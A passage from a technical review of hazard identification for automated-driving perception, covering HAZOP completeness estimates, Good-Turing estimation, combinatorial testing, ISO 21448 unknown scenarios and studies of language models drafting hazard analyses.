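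The estimate depends heavily on how the auditor matches the entries. One company wrote "human error" where the other had separate entries for stress, poor training and poor manuals. If the second auditor had accepted 30 matches instead of 35, the estimated total would have been 54.7, and the number of hazards that both companies missed would have risen from about one to about four. Some of the apparent improvement between the two comparisons may therefore come from a more generous auditor.

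The companies gave the same severity to only 23 of the 35 hazards they shared, and for two hazards one company chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Different designs explain some of the disagreement, since one company used more toxic materials.

The CV-HAZOP team could have made the same calculation, because its analysts first worked separately on the same combinations. If their original notes still exist, someone could count the overlaps without repeating the year of work. The result would probably be too low, but it would be the first estimate of how many hazards the team missed.

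### How much HAZOP finds

Accident reports are a better reference than a second team's list because they do not depend on what analysts can imagine. In his 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas tested HAZOP against accident reports and other methods of analysis, and by having analysts study the same object separately. The table gives his results as Caseley and colleagues report them.

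| Measure | What it compares | Result for HAZOP |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | One analyst's or team's findings with everything found in the experiment | 50% to 100% |
| Coverage | HAZOP's findings with all findings of the kind it is meant to look for | 89% |
| Validity | HAZOP's findings with the hazards in accident reports | 71% |

Reliability for hazards reached 100% in only one of three experiments. It fell as low as 50% when the comparison included the deviations and underlying factors that lead to accidents. In one case, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. Suokas attributed many of the omissions to the search itself, which he considered closer to a heuristic than to an algorithm. Two careful teams can therefore follow the same steps and arrive at different lists, which weakens the argument that a list is complete because the analysis visited every combination.

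Suokas and Pyy (1988) later arrived at a lower figure in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*. They collected 51 incident descriptions from seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a data bank, then judged which contributing factors HAZOP and three other methods would have identified in an analysis of the whole plant. They estimated that the four methods together would have identified 55% of the factors overall, with 66% for physical causes, 49% for human ones, and 33% for those in management and information. These figures rest on judgement because nobody carried out the analyses, and people who already know how an accident happened may overestimate how easily a method would have predicted it.

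MacGregor's *Results Matter* compares HAZOP with Process Flow Failure Modes (PFFM), a method that starts from the failure of each component. At an oil facility, the HAZOP team listed 58 different causes of trouble and PFFM produced 93. At a gas well, the figures were 67 and 119. MacGregor promotes PFFM, and a longer list is not necessarily better. At the oil facility, the HAZOP team found about as many causes as PFFM in the first two sections of the plant, but only 39% and 20% as many in the last two. MacGregor suggests that the team was tired or short of time. The team also found five causes that PFFM could not have found from the drawings, because they depended on what the staff knew about the site.

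He also cites a review of 21 major US accidents between 1998 and 2008, in which the most common contributing failure was a hazard analysis that had missed a credible cause. These accidents cannot be used to calculate HAZOP's recall, because a study of accidents leaves out the hazards that an analysis caught in time.

The figures from process plants do not apply directly to cameras, but they make it hard to believe that a first HAZOP of computer vision found nearly every hazard, even with a year of work and at least three authors on each location.

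A similar back-test of CV-HAZOP would take fairly little work. One group would describe the causes of a sample of perception failures without seeing the catalogue, and a second group would look for an entry matching each cause. The sample would need to include failures on clear days. The crashes in the US investigation of Tesla all happened in poor visibility, so using only those would favour the catalogue. The second group would also need a strict rule for matches, since an entry such as "models are incomplete" fits almost any failure of a learned model.

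### Estimates from failures in use

A company that records its failures can estimate how often it will meet a new type, even without a reference list. The method is known as Good-Turing estimation:

share of future failures of unseen types ≈ types recorded exactly once ÷ all recorded failures

Suppose engineers sort 1,000 failures from vehicles in use by type, and 12 of the failures are each the only one of their type. About 1.2% of future failures should then be of a type not yet on the list, because a failure picked at random from the 1,000 has a 12 in 1,000 chance of being a type not found among the other 999.

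The 1.2% is the share of failures that come from unseen types, and it does not determine how many of those types exist. There could be three, or three thousand very rare ones. The share is usually more useful for safety than the number of types, because it gives more weight to hazards that drivers meet often.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, apply the estimate to software defects and call it a conservative upper bound, but it is conservative only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true share 7.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true share in only 57% of the samples. A safety argument should instead use one of the bounds other statisticians have derived that hold with high probability.

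The method needs records of real encounters, so it can't be applied to the CV-HAZOP catalogue, which lists each hazard once whether it is common or rare. If each of the catalogue's 947 entries counted as one encounter, the formula would give 100%.

The way engineers collect failures also affects the estimate. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses the same estimate for programs that test software with generated inputs, where it predicts what the next generated input will reveal. Similarly, failures from a test track predict failures on that track. In video, one second of glare can fill 30 frames. An engineer who counts frames will hardly ever see a failure type only once and will get an estimate close to zero, so it is better to count separate events.

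The choice of types matters just as much. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) measures the share of situations in use that have fewer than a chosen number of examples in the data. It used recordings from motion sensors that people wore during everyday activities. One dataset had 14 types of situation when sorted by activity alone, 44 when the tilt of the sensor was added, and 78 when the intensity of movement was added as well. The share of poorly covered situations rose each time, although the recordings were the same. With a still finer division, about 95% of situations had fewer than five examples. A manufacturer could therefore lower its estimate just by sorting failures into broader groups, so it should choose the groups before it looks at the data.

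Engineers can also plot the number of different hazards found against the number of images or drives examined. This saturation curve rises steeply at first and flattens as new finds become rare. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) plots such curves for 113,767 short segments of simulated driving, about 1,100 hours in all. The drives covered over 90% of the relevant classes of situation defined by a small set of pedestrian-related features, but 3,702 of the classes defined by the full set of features never appeared. A flat curve may also mean only that the source contains no more new hazards. These drives used three maps, so more hours on them could not have revealed a hazard that the maps lacked.

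A related calculation gives the amount of driving needed to observe a rare hazard. A hazard that occurs on one drive in 10,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 30,000 drives. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) describes a version of this calculation for sets of scenario categories, in which the user has to assume a probability for a category that nobody has seen. It also warns that methods that sort scenarios by predefined tags cannot detect unknown scenarios that the tags do not cover. Engineers who sort failures by CV-HAZOP entry should therefore keep a group for failures that match no entry, which may be the most informative group.

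### Combinations of hazards

Even a complete list of single hazards would give little information about how they combine. The 289 relevant entries in the first stereo audit form 41,616 pairs and nearly four million groups of three. HAZOP changes one parameter at a time, so a team considers a pair only if a guideword happens to suggest it. The guideword "as well as" sometimes does, as in the catalogue's example of two lights shining on the same object.

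Two hazards can cause a failure together even if a system copes with each alone. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, a pedestrian 50 metres away keeps 22% of the original contrast. Dirt on the glass that replaces half the light from the scene with a uniform haze leaves 50%. Both together leave 11%. A detector that needs 15% would pass separate tests for fog and dirt but miss the pedestrian when both are present.

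Tests with simulated weather show a similar effect. In the study by Li and colleagues, the detector that scored best in clear weather passed or failed in fog depending on how dark the scene was. No one knows how many of the 41,616 pairs show this effect, and many of the pairs could not occur.

Molloy and McDermid's method combines functions, parameters, guidewords and driving situations, and they mention a risk of "combinatorial explosion". They advise analysts to choose a suitable level of detail and to note when a guideword only repeats an earlier result. This keeps the tables short but does not extend the analysis to pairs of causes.

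Software testers often use combinatorial testing, which covers every pair of settings with far fewer tests than covering every combination would need. For example, rain, darkness, a dirty lens and a dark coat can each be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations, but five images are enough to show every pair of values.

| Image | Rain | Darkness | Dirty lens | Dark coat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
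| 1 | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Image 4 shows three of the conditions at once, but no image shows all four. None shows rain alone either, so after a failure on image 4, the tester would need simpler images to find out which condition mattered.

This saving is smaller for a long list of hazards, because an image can show only a few of them clearly. An image with five hazards covers ten pairs, so covering all 41,616 pairs would take at least 4,162 images. That is nearly as many as WildDash 2 contains, and each would have to show a specific set of five hazards.

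Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, use a measure called k-projection coverage, which checks whether a dataset contains the combinations of any k conditions (pairs, if k = 2). The software can also suggest missing combinations, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow. People then have to filter these by how likely they are and how hard they would be to photograph. Sahu and Carlan used this and other measures to enlarge two test sets, one for stop signs and one for railway tracks, and the networks scored lower on the enlarged sets. This result is encouraging but partly circular, because their process favours new images that lower the score.

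An empty cell in a table of pairs may represent an impossible combination rather than a gap. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* notes that some kinds of scenario occur only on certain road layouts. An expert therefore has to separate impossible pairs from missing ones. It would be sensible to start with pairs of conditions that affect the same thing, such as any two of fog, darkness and dirt, which all reduce contrast, and to leave unrelated pairs for later.

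### Unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four groups by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The unknown hazardous group is the difficult one. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the standard requires manufacturers to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and to use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the method as reducing the unknown hazardous group until no unreasonable risk remains.

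A manufacturer can therefore satisfy the standard with an incomplete list, provided that the missing scenarios are rare or mild enough. This seems a more realistic aim than a complete list, but showing that it has been met takes a lot of driving. A manufacturer that accepts at most one dangerous perception error per million kilometres has to drive about 3 million kilometres without such an error to be 95% confident of meeting that limit, or about 4.7 million if one occurs. The test drives also have to resemble normal use, and a major software update can make the earlier results less relevant.

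Good-Turing estimation can narrow this down to failures of unseen types. If the 1,000 failures in the earlier example occurred over 10 million kilometres, the vehicles had 100 failures per million kilometres. At that rate, about 1.2 failures per million kilometres, or 1.2%, would be of unseen types. The manufacturer would then have to estimate how many of these could cause harm.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that the standard also requires monitoring in the field after release, including checking whether the estimate of the remaining risk was accurate. Each new type of failure found this way could be added to a hazard list.

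Statistical testing can show that a list is incomplete without showing what is missing. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) criticises existing methods for not helping engineers to identify new conditions that matter for safety. In one of these methods, experts choose which conditions to include in a statistical model and the data supply only the probabilities, so any condition the experts leave out stays out. Guidewords are useful here because they help experts think of conditions to include.

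### Hazard lists from language models

Language models could be cheap additional analysts. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same plant diagram for a chemical HAZOP and compared the resulting worksheets with one prepared by experts. All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, 34.3 per worksheet, but at most about 13 of those can have been valid.

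In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases about unintended acceleration or drive force in cars from industrial safety analyses, and set aside 1,000 to test nine models. The models had to describe the hazard in a given traffic situation and then rate its risk under ISO 26262. They identified the people at risk almost perfectly in most tests. But the best score for the logic of the hazardous event was only 0.20 out of 1, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that the models generally do well at generating such events. One of the main problems was that the models left out important details of the situation.

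The models did poorly on the risk ratings too. The best F1 score, averaged over the rating classes, was 0.26, whereas two engineers reviewing the same material agreed on about 90% of it before they settled their differences. Asking the models to explain their reasoning first raised the share of safety-relevant cases that they wrongly rated QM, the class for ordinary quality control, from 14.9% to 41.0%.

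*SAFARI* does not measure completeness, because the test supplies both the malfunction and the situation. Two 2024 studies of security analysis report recall. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Preliminary Security Risk Analysis*, a model with extra training for the task found about 88% of the risks, by a weighted measure, and did better than six of seven human experts. A general-purpose model did worse than the experts. In *Beyond Words*, all five models had higher recall than the experts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

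*Beyond Words* also reports that the experts never added anything to the reference list, and it describes the models as better at discovering hidden risks. If a model can find valid risks that the reference lacks, recall against that reference measures completeness only roughly. The models were also much faster. Two experts spent 148 and 211 minutes on their analyses, while a person took 38 minutes on average to review one analysis.

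Results from using language models for STPA, the analysis of hazardous control actions, are mixed. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to analyze automatic emergency braking and found it too unreliable to work alone, though they thought it might outperform experts in a carefully designed process. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in the analyses ChatGPT and Gemini produced unaided.

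A model can also fill in every cell of a table, which makes its work look more complete than it is. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), a program listed 156 possible hazardous control actions, and Claude Opus 4.8 linked every one to a hazard and a safety constraint, marking none as inapplicable. The paper describes this chain as "closed by construction", so the full set of links reflects how the program built the table. The matrix of meaningful combinations in CV-HAZOP has the same limitation.

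These results support using a language model alongside a human team, with people checking each entry. A reviewer can reject a false entry in a few minutes, but a hazard that nobody lists may go untested for years. The models tested so far are not good enough to decide which hazards matter, although newer ones may do better.

Two runs of the same model would make poor teams for capture-recapture, because they share the same training and would tend to miss the same hazards. Testing a model's recall against CV-HAZOP would also be misleading, because the catalogue has been public since 2015 and may be in the training data, so the model could reproduce its entries. A fairer test would use perception failures that occurred after the model's training ended, and would also test a human team that had not heard of those failures.
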